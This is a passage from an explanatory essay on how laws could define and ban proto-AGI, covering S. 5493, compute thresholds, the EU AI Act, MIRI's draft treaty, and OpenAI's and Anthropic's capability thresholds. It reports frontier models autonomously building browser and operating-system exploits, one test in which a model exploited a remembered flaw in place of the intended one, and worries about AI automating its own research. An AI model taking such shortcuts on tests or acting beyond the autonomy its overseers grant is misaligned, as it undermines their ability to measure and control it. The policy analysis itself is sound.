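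The later wording would have allowed GPT-5, because two abilities out of ten are not most, and a full score on that index shows only that a model has matched a well-educated adult. Astra's status would be uncertain. OpenAI could advertise the model as AGI and still argue that it was legal, since a system can match people across most tasks without exceeding them.

The precursor rule is the part most likely to ban existing models. Reason, which opposes the bill, bases this argument on the sponsors' own release of 23 September. The release says that AI models can already get round restrictions to hack into computers, which is a listed trait, and "can automate research to build smarter AI". If that is accurate, the bill bans models that the leading companies already have. Reason accepts that people could dispute whether the speed-up METR found is "great" enough, but points out that automating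 research is enough for a ban, whatever the speed-up.

This is a strong argument, but a court would not have to accept it. A press release isn't the text of a law, and automating "the process" could mean automating all of it. A model that runs experiments while people choose the questions has automated only part. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* says the bill targets "recursive self-improvement", which it explains as AI models building more advanced versions of themselves without human input. On that reading, present systems would be legal as long as people have a real part in the work. Reason reports that the bill uses the term once, without defining it.

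S. 5493 has little chance of becoming law in its present form. Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) considered its passage unlikely in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. In November 2026, Casar said he wanted a "skinny bill" in the next Congress, limited to recursive self-improvement, that might attract some Republicans. Such a bill could drop the comparison with people, which would remove many of these difficulties, but its drafters would then have to say how much of AI research a system may do.

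### What each position of the line costs

Stricter wording catches more dangerous systems but also flags more harmless ones, while looser wording does the opposite. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 systems, of which 10 are dangerous, and the test catches 90 percent of the dangerous systems and clears 95 percent of the rest. It flags 9 dangerous systems and about 50 harmless ones, and misses one dangerous system.

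To see what happens when the regulator moves the line, assume that the scores of the harmless systems form a bell curve, and that the scores of the dangerous ones form another bell curve of the same width, centred higher up. The two percentages then fix the distance between the centres at about 2.9 standard deviations (the standard deviation is the usual measure of a bell curve's width). Four possible lines give these average results:

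| Position of the line | Dangerous systems caught | Dangerous systems missed | Harmless systems banned | Share of bans that are correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Very low | 9.9 | 0.1 | 271 | 4% |
| Low | 9 | 1 | 50 | 15% |
| High | 7 | 3 | 8 | 47% |
| Very high | 5 | 5 | 2 | 75% |

As the threshold is lowered, catching each additional dangerous system requires more wrongful bans. Moving it from "high" to "low" catches two more dangerous systems, with about 21 wrongful bans for each. Moving it from "low" to "very low" results in about 250 wrongful bans for each additional dangerous system caught.

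Where the line should go depends on how much worse a miss is than a wrongful ban. If a legislature would accept *C* wrongful bans to prevent one miss, it should choose the position that makes this total as small as possible:

$$\text{cost} = C \times \text{dangerous systems missed} + \text{harmless systems banned}$$

Of the four positions, "high" is the cheapest when *C* is 10, "low" when it is 100, and "very low" when it is 1,000.

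Much of the dispute over S. 5493 is about the size of *C*, so the two sides could agree about every test result and still want to draw the line in different places. According to Roll Call, Sanders fears an event on the scale of Chernobyl or a global pandemic, so he presumably puts *C* very high. ITIF (2026), a technology-policy think tank, called a ban on advances in AI "a profound mistake". It listed faster medical research, better productivity and lower costs for families among the benefits at stake, which suggests a much lower *C*.

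A better test would reduce both errors, which moving the line cannot do. A worse test makes every position of the line unattractive. Suppose Goertzel and Wigmore were partly right, so that dangerous systems scored only one standard deviation above harmless ones on average. To catch 9 of the 10 dangerous systems, the regulator would then have to ban about 605 of the 990 harmless ones.

A real regulator would also know less than the one in the example. To measure what share of dangerous systems a test catches, it would need dangerous systems to try the test on, and the law is supposed to prevent anyone from building them. The regulator could estimate the false-positive rate from the many harmless products already on sale, but the 90 percent figure would be close to a guess.

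### Whether the line needs to mark anything real

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that AGI is a useful place to draw a line. In *AGI Is Not a Milestone* (2025), they argue that no threshold of capability will produce sudden effects. No event as unmistakable as the first nuclear explosion would mark the arrival of AGI, and the economic effects would come gradually as companies learned to use the technology. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power, which depends on what people allow it to control. On their view, policymakers would have no particular reason to act if a company announced that it had built AGI.

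Someone drafting a ban can draw a line even if nothing special happens there. In most US states, the blood-alcohol limit for drivers is 0.08 percent, although a driver at 0.079 is hardly any safer than one at 0.081. Legislatures chose a figure because courts and drivers needed one. A ban on proto-AGI could also use a chosen line, set some distance below the level that the legislature fears, so the drafter would need a safety margin instead of a natural boundary.

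The margin has to allow for progress between the test and any action on the result, and for errors in the test:

$$\text{line} = \text{feared level} - (\text{progress per year} \times \text{delay in years}) - \text{test error}$$

Suppose a legislature fears systems that score 90 on the index of Hendrycks and colleagues. Enforcement takes a year, and a score can be wrong by 5 points. The top score rose by about 12 points a year between the releases of GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the line should be at 73, which leaves 12 points for a year of progress and 5 for error. If progress became twice as fast, the line would have to come down to about 60, only three points above GPT-5. Two models are a poor basis for a rate, however, and METR found a doubling in the pace of progress on a different measure. A line low enough to allow for rapid progress could ban systems that people have used for a year without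 a catastrophe.

This reply answers one half of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection better than the other. Traffic researchers can show that the risk of a crash rises with blood alcohol, so a lower limit is reliably safer. Nobody has shown that risk rises in a similar way with scores on an index of generality, and the figure of 90 in the example is invented. If the danger depends mainly on the access and authority that people give a system, two models with the same score could present very different risks. A wider margin wouldn't fix that, because the score wouldn't measure the main source of the danger.

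A margin based on test scores also cannot be applied until a developer has built a model to test. The pause in S. 5493 avoids this problem by using the number of training operations, which a developer can estimate before training begins.

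## Using training compute as a stand-in

Many recent proposals to regulate advanced AI, including the pause in S. 5493, depend on a count of training operations. Lawmakers use the count as an easily measured proxy for the property they want to regulate, which for a ban on proto-AGI is how general and capable a model will be.

### Why legislators count operations

A developer has to plan a training run and reserve the chips, so it knows roughly how many operations the run will take before training starts. EU law makes use of this by requiring the developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will take more than 10^25 operations to train, even if training is still under way.

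Officials can also check the compute count against equipment. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why computing power suits regulators: they can detect it, measure it and deny people access to it, and the chip supply chain is concentrated.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) present a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They estimate that sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. They think governments could easily find a data centre with 100,000 such chips, but might struggle to find a group of fewer than 100.

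Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what models can do, but they settled on limiting compute because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Even for finished models, the EU's AI Office considered benchmarks "too immature" for reliable classification, according to the law firm Mason Hayes & Curran.

### Working out the figure

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a rule of thumb for a common type of language model:

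$$C \approx 6 \times P \times D$$

Here *C* is the number of operations, *P* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. For each token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter to make a prediction. Calculating how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations per parameter, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore needs

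$$6 \times (70 \times 10^{9}) \times (15 \times 10^{12}) = 6.3 \times 10^{24}$$

An inspector who doubts the developer's figure can estimate the compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their top speed and the share of that speed they reached. An H100 can do at most 989 trillion operations a second. At half that speed, the same training run would take 10,000 chips about 15 days. If the data centre's records show twice as many chip-hours, the developer needs to explain the difference.

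Neither method is exact. The rule of thumb assumes that a model uses all its parameters for every token, which many recent models don't. The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent, so a model reported at 8 × 10^24 could be at 10.4 × 10^24, above the 10^25 threshold.

Someone also has to decide which operations count. For the 10^25 threshold, the Commission counts fine-tuning and generating training text that the developer keeps private, even if the developer later discards most of it. It leaves out safety testing, failed experiments, and the training of any larger model that the developer distilled to make the current one.

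### Where the lines stand

The 70-billion-parameter model is on different sides of the lines that legislators and researchers have drawn:

| Rule | Line (operations) | What happens above the line | Model at 6.3 × 10^24 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MIRI researchers' draft treaty | 10^22 | Training needs approval and monitoring | Above |
| EU guidelines | 10^23 | The model counts as general-purpose if it also generates certain kinds of output | Above |
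| MIRI researchers' draft treaty | 10^24 | Training is illegal | Above |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | The law presumes that the model poses systemic risk | Below |
| S. 5493 | 10^25 | Development pauses | Below |
| S. 2938 | 10^26 | The developer must join a federal testing programme | Below |

The figure of 10^26 is common in the United States. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, uses it, and so did the federal AI Diffusion Framework. Congress Docket reports that S. 2938 would let the Secretary of Energy replace the figure with another definition, with Congress's approval. A more recent federal proposal selects companies by size. Its strictest duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary, Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*.

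The line for an outright ban is lower than most of the lines for testing and paperwork because Scher and colleagues fear that missing a dangerous model could lead to human extinction, and they admit that nobody knows how much training would produce one. Their limit would have stopped two well-known models of 2025, DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10^24 operations) and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10^24). They describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

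### The EU's condition on what a model generates

The EU's AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks". The Commission decided that it could not list those tasks precisely, so its July 2025 guidelines offer an indicative criterion. A model meets it if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can either generate language (as text or speech) or turn text into images or video.

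The Commission gives language special weight because a model can use it to communicate, store knowledge and reason. It chose 10^23 to match the compute that developers typically use to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. An earlier draft had suggested 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). The Commission raised the figure because the models below 10^23 in its first set of examples came from universities and research nonprofits, and it didn't consider those models typical of the ones the Act should cover.

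A smaller model can still take more compute to train than a larger one. Among the eight models the Commission used to justify the threshold, one with 600 million parameters is above it and one with 3.8 billion is below it, because the smaller model trained on about eleven times as much text.

The output condition easily excludes some narrow systems. The Commission's examples include models trained with 10^24 operations to play chess or model the weather. Both exceed the compute threshold, but they generate neither language nor pictures from text, so the criterion doesn't cover them. The same reasoning would exclude the protein-structure model.

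A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 operations meets both parts of the criterion, because a transcript is text. But the Commission says that it is not a general-purpose model if transcription is all it can do competently, and takes the same view of models that generate music or sharpen images. In general, a model that meets the criterion is not covered if it "exceptionally" lacks generality, and a model that fails the criterion is covered if it exceptionally has generality.

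This exception gives sensible results, but it requires the judgement about breadth that the compute threshold was supposed to avoid. Suppose the transcription model can also translate, summarise a meeting and answer questions about what people said. An official must decide whether these tasks are a narrow set or a wide range, and the 10^23 figure doesn't help. In practice, the criterion settles the easy cases and creates a starting presumption in the others.

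The criterion applies to models, so a product has to be judged by the model underneath it. NatWest's team did no training for its call-centre agent, and the only compute figure available is that of the underlying model. The household robot is a less clear case, because the Commission treats all later development by the same company as part of the original model's life. A robot model that Google makes from Gemini might therefore count legally as Gemini, no matter how much of Gemini's breadth it has lost.

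The EU definition also leaves out models that a company uses only for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. This makes sense in a law about the market, but a ban on proto-AGI would have to cover a frontier model that its developer never sells.

### What changed in 2026

The EU's compute thresholds became enforceable, but their values appear to have stayed the same. On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained powers to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine developers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to continue them, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. It plans to use its formal powers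 when those discussions fail.

The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a legal instrument (a delegated act), and it has been under pressure to do so. France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. But Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, even though tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months.

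Those numbers will probably keep growing. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 81 above 10^26. An agency with a fixed staff would have less time for each model, so it would have a reason to raise the threshold.

The Act's own standard also moves upwards. The 10^25 figure creates a presumption that a model has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Commission says this level will change as models improve. A developer can rebut the presumption by showing that its model is well behind the leaders, but not by pointing to filters or other safeguards. A model could therefore stop qualifying because competitors had overtaken it, even though it was as dangerous as before. This is reasonable for a regulator who wants to concentrate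 on the leading models, but a ban on proto-AGI needs a threshold that stays at the point where models become dangerous.

### Efficiency gains

That level of ability gets cheaper to reach every year, which is a reason to lower the line. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given capability fall by a factor of three each year. If the yearly factor is *r*, the time until a capability costs a tenth as much is

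$$t = \frac{\log 10}{\log r}$$

If the training compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, a capability that now takes 10^26 operations will take 10^25 after about 2.1 years. If it falls sixfold each year, the same drop will take about 1.3 years. A law with a threshold of 10^26 operations would by then miss models as capable as the ones it was meant to cover.

The EU's line for systemic risk, 10^25 operations, dates from 2023. If training efficiency improved threefold in each of the next three years, a developer in 2026 could match a 2023 model trained with 10^25 operations by using about 3.7 × 10^23. That is far below the systemic-risk line and less than four times the EU's line for ordinary general-purpose models.

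Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the operations needed by a factor of 7.2. That equals nearly two years of average progress, and regulators might have little warning of the next such invention.

So regulators will want to raise the compute threshold if their main concern is workload, or lower it if their main concern is covering every system above a fixed level of danger. A better estimate of compute wouldn't settle that disagreement.

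### Compute that the count leaves out

Training compute also doesn't include the computation a model does once people start using it. A model often does better if it reasons through a problem in many steps, or writes a hundred answers and keeps the best one.

The 70-billion-parameter model uses about 140 billion operations to produce one token. A hundred attempts at a problem, each a million tokens long, would take about 1.4 × 10^19 operations. Training the model took 450,000 times as many, so even many long attempts at one problem use little compute by comparison.

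In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord (2025) argues that extra computation at inference could make a model below a training-compute threshold as powerful as models above it. A model may stop improving long before the computation runs out, and Ord doubts that a GPT-4-level model could make good use of most of a 100,000-fold increase. But he sees no easy way to include inference computation in the threshold, since the result would then depend on how people use the model as well as on the model itself, and two customers could run the same parameters, one legally and the other illegally.

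Distillation creates another gap. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10^25 operations, then uses it to train a new model with 8 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, training the small model takes 4.8 × 10^23 operations. The developer must add the operations the large model used to generate any private training text, but not the 5 × 10^25 used to train the large model itself. The small model may be almost as good as the large one at many tasks and still have a total well below 10^25.

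Counting the teacher's training compute would close this gap but harm narrow AI. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, distilling a general model into a new network was one of the more promising ways to produce a narrow one. If every student's total included its teacher's compute, a billing assistant distilled from a frontier model would exceed the threshold no matter how little it could do.

Fine-tuning also takes little compute, typically less than 1 percent of the amount used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). A developer could therefore add a good deal of skill to a model just below a compute threshold without crossing it.

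### Large harmless models and small dangerous ones

Even an exact count of training compute wouldn't measure how many kinds of task a model can do. The Commission's weather model, at 10^24 operations, used more compute than many chatbots and can do only one kind. Scher and colleagues' limit for new models applies whatever a model outputs, so it would ban a slightly larger weather model unless an official exempted it. A small model trained on biological data could be dangerous and still fall below every threshold in the table.

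Among language models built in the same year by similar methods, the ones trained with more compute are usually more capable. Compute is a much weaker guide when comparing a language model with a weather model, or models built several years apart, but a legal threshold has to work for all of them.

### First filter or final verdict

Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, thinks these problems discredit fixed thresholds. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* quotes her 2024 paper on their limitations, in which she calls the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She describes hard-coded thresholds as "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

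Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, want regulators to use compute for a more limited purpose, as a first filter to pick out models that deserve closer examination. They accept that compute thresholds are not sufficient and call them "one tool among many". Capability tests would supplement the filter, so they think it is a mistake to ask which is better. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, also treat compute as an imprecise way to select models for further attention.

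The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because Hooker's strongest criticism is of compute thresholds that stay fixed, and Heim and Koessler want more research on how to update them. Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a filter for choosing which models to evaluate, which gives little support to a ban based on compute alone. If a filter wrongly selects a harmless model, its developer has to go through an evaluation, whereas a ban would stop the developer from building it.

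Hooker's criticism still applies to a compute filter when it misses a dangerous model. Suppose a regulator has 1,000 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and the filter selects 100 for testing, including 8 of the dangerous ones. However good the later test is, it can't find the other 2, because the regulator never runs it on them. The filter should therefore use a low compute threshold. The regulator would have to test more models, but no model would be wrongly banned just because the filter selected it.

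Heim and Koessler also see promise in effective compute, which adjusts the number of training operations for improvements in training methods. If methods become three times more efficient in a year, 10^25 operations at the end of the year count as 3 × 10^25 at the start. This would keep a threshold from going out of date as quickly, but measuring the improvement requires deciding when two models are equally capable, and the answer depends on the tasks chosen. The adjustment also wouldn't distinguish a broad model from a narrow one.

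### How MIRI's draft treats narrow AI and falling thresholds

Scher and colleagues do base a ban on compute, so they have to deal with both problems. They protect narrow AI partly by leaving existing models in use. Under their treaty, a company could keep running the version of ChatGPT it already had, so the chatbot and the call-centre agent could remain in service. This answers part of Goertzel and Pitt's economic argument, because the public would lose future improvements but would not have to go back to the search engines of 1997.

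Developers could also keep adapting models from before the agreement, using up to 10^23 operations. For a model trained with 10^25 operations, that is 1 percent of the original compute, which is enough for most fine-tuning. A robot company could probably train an old model to do household chores within this limit, though it would need approval to use more than 10^22 operations.

A technical body set up under the treaty could exempt new narrow systems, authorising training even above 10^24 FLOP for self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other uses that its director considered safe. The United States and China could each veto the decision. But the treaty contains no test for deciding which systems are narrow enough, so a weather service that wanted to train a larger model would have to persuade the director.

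Scher and colleagues put the limit at 10^24, a third of what DeepSeek-V3 had needed, partly as a buffer against better algorithms, which reduce the compute needed for dangerous abilities. At the rate of algorithmic progress they cite, the buffer would last about a year. The director could lower the limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it.

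The limit can't keep falling forever, because inspectors would eventually have to monitor ordinary computers. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then two and a half years from now a single H100 could do what sixteen can do today. Scher and colleagues therefore also want to ban research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, drug discovery and robots for particular tasks, would stay legal as long as it didn't advance general abilities.

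That condition is hard to apply. A team that finds a way to train a medical model with a tenth of the data may have found a method that works for any model, and might not know it until somebody tried. OpenCog's developers had the same difficulty with modules that worked both as narrow products and as parts of a general system. Under the treaty, an official would have to decide which kind of research the medical team was doing, possibly before the team had any results.

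## Testing for dangerous capabilities instead of generality

An index of generality, a comparison with people and a count of training operations are all meant to measure how broad or capable a system is. Legislatures care about that mainly because they expect broad, capable systems to be dangerous, so a drafter could test for the danger directly. The objector Goertzel and Pitt imagined was talking about danger, but they replied by discussing the border between narrow AI and AGI instead.

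### Narrow systems can be dangerous and general ones harmless

Breadth and danger can vary separately, which gives four combinations:

| | Little danger | Serious danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Narrow** | A chess engine | A drug-discovery model that proposes toxic molecules |
| **General** | A small language model | GPT-6 Astra without its safeguards |

Dangerous narrow systems already exist. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who worked in drug discovery, reported that their model had proposed about 40,000 molecules it predicted to be toxic in under six hours. The team made none of them, so the figure shows how fast the model could produce candidates, not how many would have been toxic. Because the model only proposed molecules, it would score close to zero on the index of Hendrycks and colleagues, and a ban on general AI would not cover it.

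Biological design tools, which predict or design proteins, DNA and other biological material, raise the same problem. A specialised tool can still beat a frontier model at parts of this work. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that came out with the model, includes a DNA-design test in which Astra's designs beat those of Ledidi, a free specialised program, only 11 percent of the time. (OpenAI is retiring the test because it scores designs by other models' predictions, without laboratory results.)

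A general model can also use a specialised tool. On a task from gene-therapy research, a simple method based on ESM-2, a free protein model, scored 0.288, where 1 is a perfect ranking. Astra scored 0.528 when given output from an ESM model. A regulator who tested only the protein model would not have learned what a frontier model could do with it. The protein-structure model among the six test cases could therefore go in either column, depending on what uses it.

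The small language model, by contrast, will try to answer questions on almost any subject, but its answers are often poor. A ban based only on generality would prohibit this model and allow the drug-discovery model.

### How developers' capability thresholds work

AI companies already test their models for particular dangers, as OpenAI does under its Preparedness Framework and Anthropic does under its Responsible Scaling Policy. Both policies use capability thresholds, each of which specifies a harm and a level of ability that would make it much easier to cause. The company then needs tests for that level and a rule for turning the results into a decision.

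OpenAI has two capability levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model is "High" if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It is "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or could complete the whole engineering process without a person. OpenAI believes a lack of laboratory skill is the main obstacle for novices, so its four tests for the High level are about fixing experiments that have gone wrong. Each test has a reference score based on human experts' results, in most cases their 80th percentile.

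| Test for the High level | Reference score | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 56% | 63% |
| Errors in published laboratory protocols | 54% | 41% | 45% |
| Knowledge that comes from hands-on work | 80% | 63% | 90% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 36% | 48% | 63% |

OpenAI concluded that Astra scored above the threshold on three of the four tests and treated it as High as a precaution. Astra declined many questions because OpenAI had trained it to, and OpenAI counted those refusals as correct answers to avoid underestimating what the model knew. Without that adjustment, Astra would have scored above the threshold on two tests. OpenAI doesn't state how many tests a model has to pass to be High, so another official with the same results could reasonably reach a different verdict.

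Setting the reference scores also requires judgement. Astra scored below the reference on all four current tests for the Critical level, but OpenAI wrote that three of the reference scores were difficult to set. It chose those three after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts, and expects to change them.

### OpenAI's Critical rating for Astra

Judgement mattered even more in OpenAI's decision about cyberattacks. Under the Preparedness Framework, a model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Hardened systems have extra protection against attack.

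On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra met the Critical threshold. On 1 September, it announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra did meet the threshold.

The evidence included Astra's score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. OpenAI suspected that memorization had inflated this score, because in one task Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and instead used another that it recalled from training. The company then built a new set of 20 recently disclosed flaws. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two previously unknown flaws during the test.

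OpenAI's security experts gave Astra the source code of a browser and of the core of an operating system, told it to break into both, and supervised it only to keep the test safe and check the results. Astra had a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy of the browser lacked some of the protections in the public version, and Astra adapted its attack to the public version in another 12 hours. It broke into the operating system within 12 hours.

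Irregular, an outside security company, got a more mixed result. Astra solved 86 of the company's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, while Sol solved 34, but Astra did not succeed against any fully hardened target or solve any of the seven hardest challenges.

None of the scores in this evidence could settle whether Astra can attack "many" hardened systems. OpenAI describes successes against one browser and one operating system, and Irregular saw no successes against fully hardened targets. OpenAI named no score that would make a model Critical and based its decision on the whole investigation. That approach seems right for a company deciding how careful to be, but a company facing a ban could have used the same results to argue that Astra was only High.

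The two announcements also apply different standards of proof. In August OpenAI tightened its controls because it couldn't show that Astra was below the threshold, and it paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements. A law with that standard would cover more of the dangerous models, but a developer might never be able to show that a capable model is below the threshold, because failing to find an attack does not prove that none exists. A law that required the regulator to show that a model was Critical would not have applied to Astra for most of August.

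Although Astra had reached the Critical level, OpenAI decided that its safeguards were sufficient, limited access to the most advanced cyber functions, and released Astra on 3 September. The threshold therefore triggers precautions. If a law had banned systems that reach the same threshold, Astra would have become illegal two days before its release.

### Anthropic's judgements on Claude Opus 5.5

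Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The company's thresholds for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1, which concerns existing weapons, and CB-2, which concerns new ones. In its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 capabilities but not CB-2.

The second verdict is based mostly on a comparison with an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from it in tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts. This is sensible evidence, but somebody has to decide which weaknesses are disqualifying.

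Comparing a new model with a cleared one is also risky when companies release models often. If each model is 5 percent better than the last, and the developer clears each one because the difference is small, then after ten releases the newest model is about 63 percent better than the one that was fully assessed. Anthropic partly guards against this by checking whether particular weaknesses remain, and a law would have to require something similar.

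On AI research, Anthropic asks whether a model could substitute for its research scientists and engineers, and whether AI has dramatically accelerated its progress. It answered no to both for Claude Opus 5 earlier in the year and again for Opus 5.5, which it described as far from substituting for its staff. It also reported that its internal measures showed no sustained doubling in the pace of development that it could attribute to AI.

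Staff cannot measure a doubling directly, because nobody can observe how fast Anthropic would have worked without AI. They have to estimate that speed and then decide how long an acceleration must last to count as sustained. As outside evidence, Anthropic cites testing that was consistent with its conclusion. METR (2026) ran one such evaluation, using five tasks over 10 business days to examine whether AI was dramatically accelerating research at Anthropic. METR described the work as preliminary and said it was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold.

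The blogger thezvi made a harsher complaint about the July model in *Claude Opus 5*. He argued that models had become so good at Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that the tests could no longer tell them apart, and that the company was "going on vibes". The complaint is fair about the research threshold, but not about the weapons assessment, which identifies specific weaknesses.

Anthropic has also changed the thresholds themselves. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the thresholds for AI research and new weapons since the previous report. A company can revise its own policy when it learns that a threshold was badly drawn, but a legislature would take longer, and developers would lobby over every revision.

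### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, proposes a way to define danger that, unlike a list of named harms, doesn't require anyone to predict the harm. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) breaks AGI down into autonomy (the ability to act independently), generality (breadth and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He thinks people are effective because they combine high levels of all three, and that machines with the same combination could replace them.

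He wants to prevent anyone from building systems that combine all three properties at or above the level of the best people, but would allow more limited ones. His legal proposals are more gradual than a single ban. Developers of systems that combine the three properties would face strict liability, so they would pay for harm even if they were not at fault. Developers of more limited systems would get protection from that liability, and regulation would be stricter for riskier systems. He would also put hard caps on computing power, which have the weaknesses of any compute threshold.

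Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, the website version of the chapter on safer alternatives, gives examples of systems with only one of the properties. An auction-bidding program is autonomous, a small language model is general, and the Go program AlphaGo is highly capable. These systems are the least worrying. Systems with two of the properties are more useful and riskier, and would take major effort to manage.

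A rough application to the six test cases looks like this:

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | Treatment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General chatbot | Low, if it only answers questions | High | High | Rules for two properties |
| Call-centre agent | Low to medium | Low as a product, high as a model | Medium to high | Lighter rules if the regulator tests the product |
| Household robot | High within the home | Low to medium | Low | Lighter rules |
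| Protein-structure model | Very low | Low | Very high in one field | Lighter rules |
| Chess engine | High during a game | Low | Very high in one game | Lighter rules |
| 2026 frontier model | Depends on the harness | High | High | Banned if its autonomy counts as high |

This works better than a ban on generality, because the general chatbot stays legal and only the frontier model might be banned. But the chatbot may run on that model, so the two could differ only in autonomy, which is the hardest of the three properties to score.

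Tests of generality and intelligence exist, even if people dispute the weighting. Autonomy depends partly on what the system can do and partly on what people let it do. In a chat window, Astra answers a question and waits for the next one. In OpenAI's browser test, it had an initial goal, web access and up to 64 subagents (copies working on parts of the task), and it worked for 29 hours without anyone directing its research. Officials would correctly call the same model passive if they tested the chatbot and highly autonomous if they tested the browser setup.

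A developer could also lower a product's autonomy on paper by making a person click "approve" every hour, but the click provides little control if the person doesn't know what the system has been doing. The website chapter's stricter standard requires either that people be "deeply and centrally involved" in what the system does, or that the developer guarantee limits on its actions, state the probability that it will break them, and justify that figure. The chapter suggests that mathematical proof could eventually supply such guarantees. Proof currently works for fairly short programs and simple properties, so the frontier model could not meet the standard this way.

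Another difficulty is that the drafter would have to choose three cutoffs instead of one, to set the level at which each property becomes "high". Aguirre defines full AGI as matching or exceeding top human experts at essentially all cognitive tasks, and notes that no person has that kind of intelligence. A ban on proto-AGI has to apply at a lower level. He describes his categories as points on "continuous spectra" and doesn't claim that they have sharp edges.

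Requiring all three properties also changes the balance between the two kinds of error. Suppose a separate test for each property catches 90 percent of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 20 percent of harmless ones, and the tests make their mistakes independently. The share of each group that all three tests flag is then

$$0.9^3 \approx 0.73 \qquad\qquad 0.2^3 = 0.008$$

Wrongful bans fall from 20 percent of harmless systems to less than 1 percent, but the share of dangerous systems missed rises from 10 percent to 27 percent. Real mistakes would not be independent, so the exact figures would differ, but the direction would be the same because a developer can escape the ban by getting below any one of the three cutoffs. For a legislature that considers one missed system catastrophic, the higher miss rate is a serious objection to banning only the combination.

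The drug-discovery model would also fall outside the stricter rules, since it is highly capable but neither general nor autonomous. Aguirre's lighter rules might still cover it, and he supports strong restrictions on the public release of dangerous systems. But applying those rules to narrow systems would require a way to recognise the dangerous ones, which would again require a list of named harms.

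### What a list of dangers misses

A list of dangerous capabilities makes the law more predictable because developers know what to test for, but it covers only dangers that someone thought of in advance. OpenAI's framework tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement, but not covert political influence. Anthropic tests how well its models can plan and run a simulated influence campaign, but its summary of the Opus 5.5 results only ranks the model against others and includes no threshold that would trigger a duty.

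A legislature could add influence campaigns to the list, and add other dangers as people notice them. It could also add a general clause for other catastrophic abilities, but developers couldn't know in advance which abilities it covered, and courts might find it too vague.

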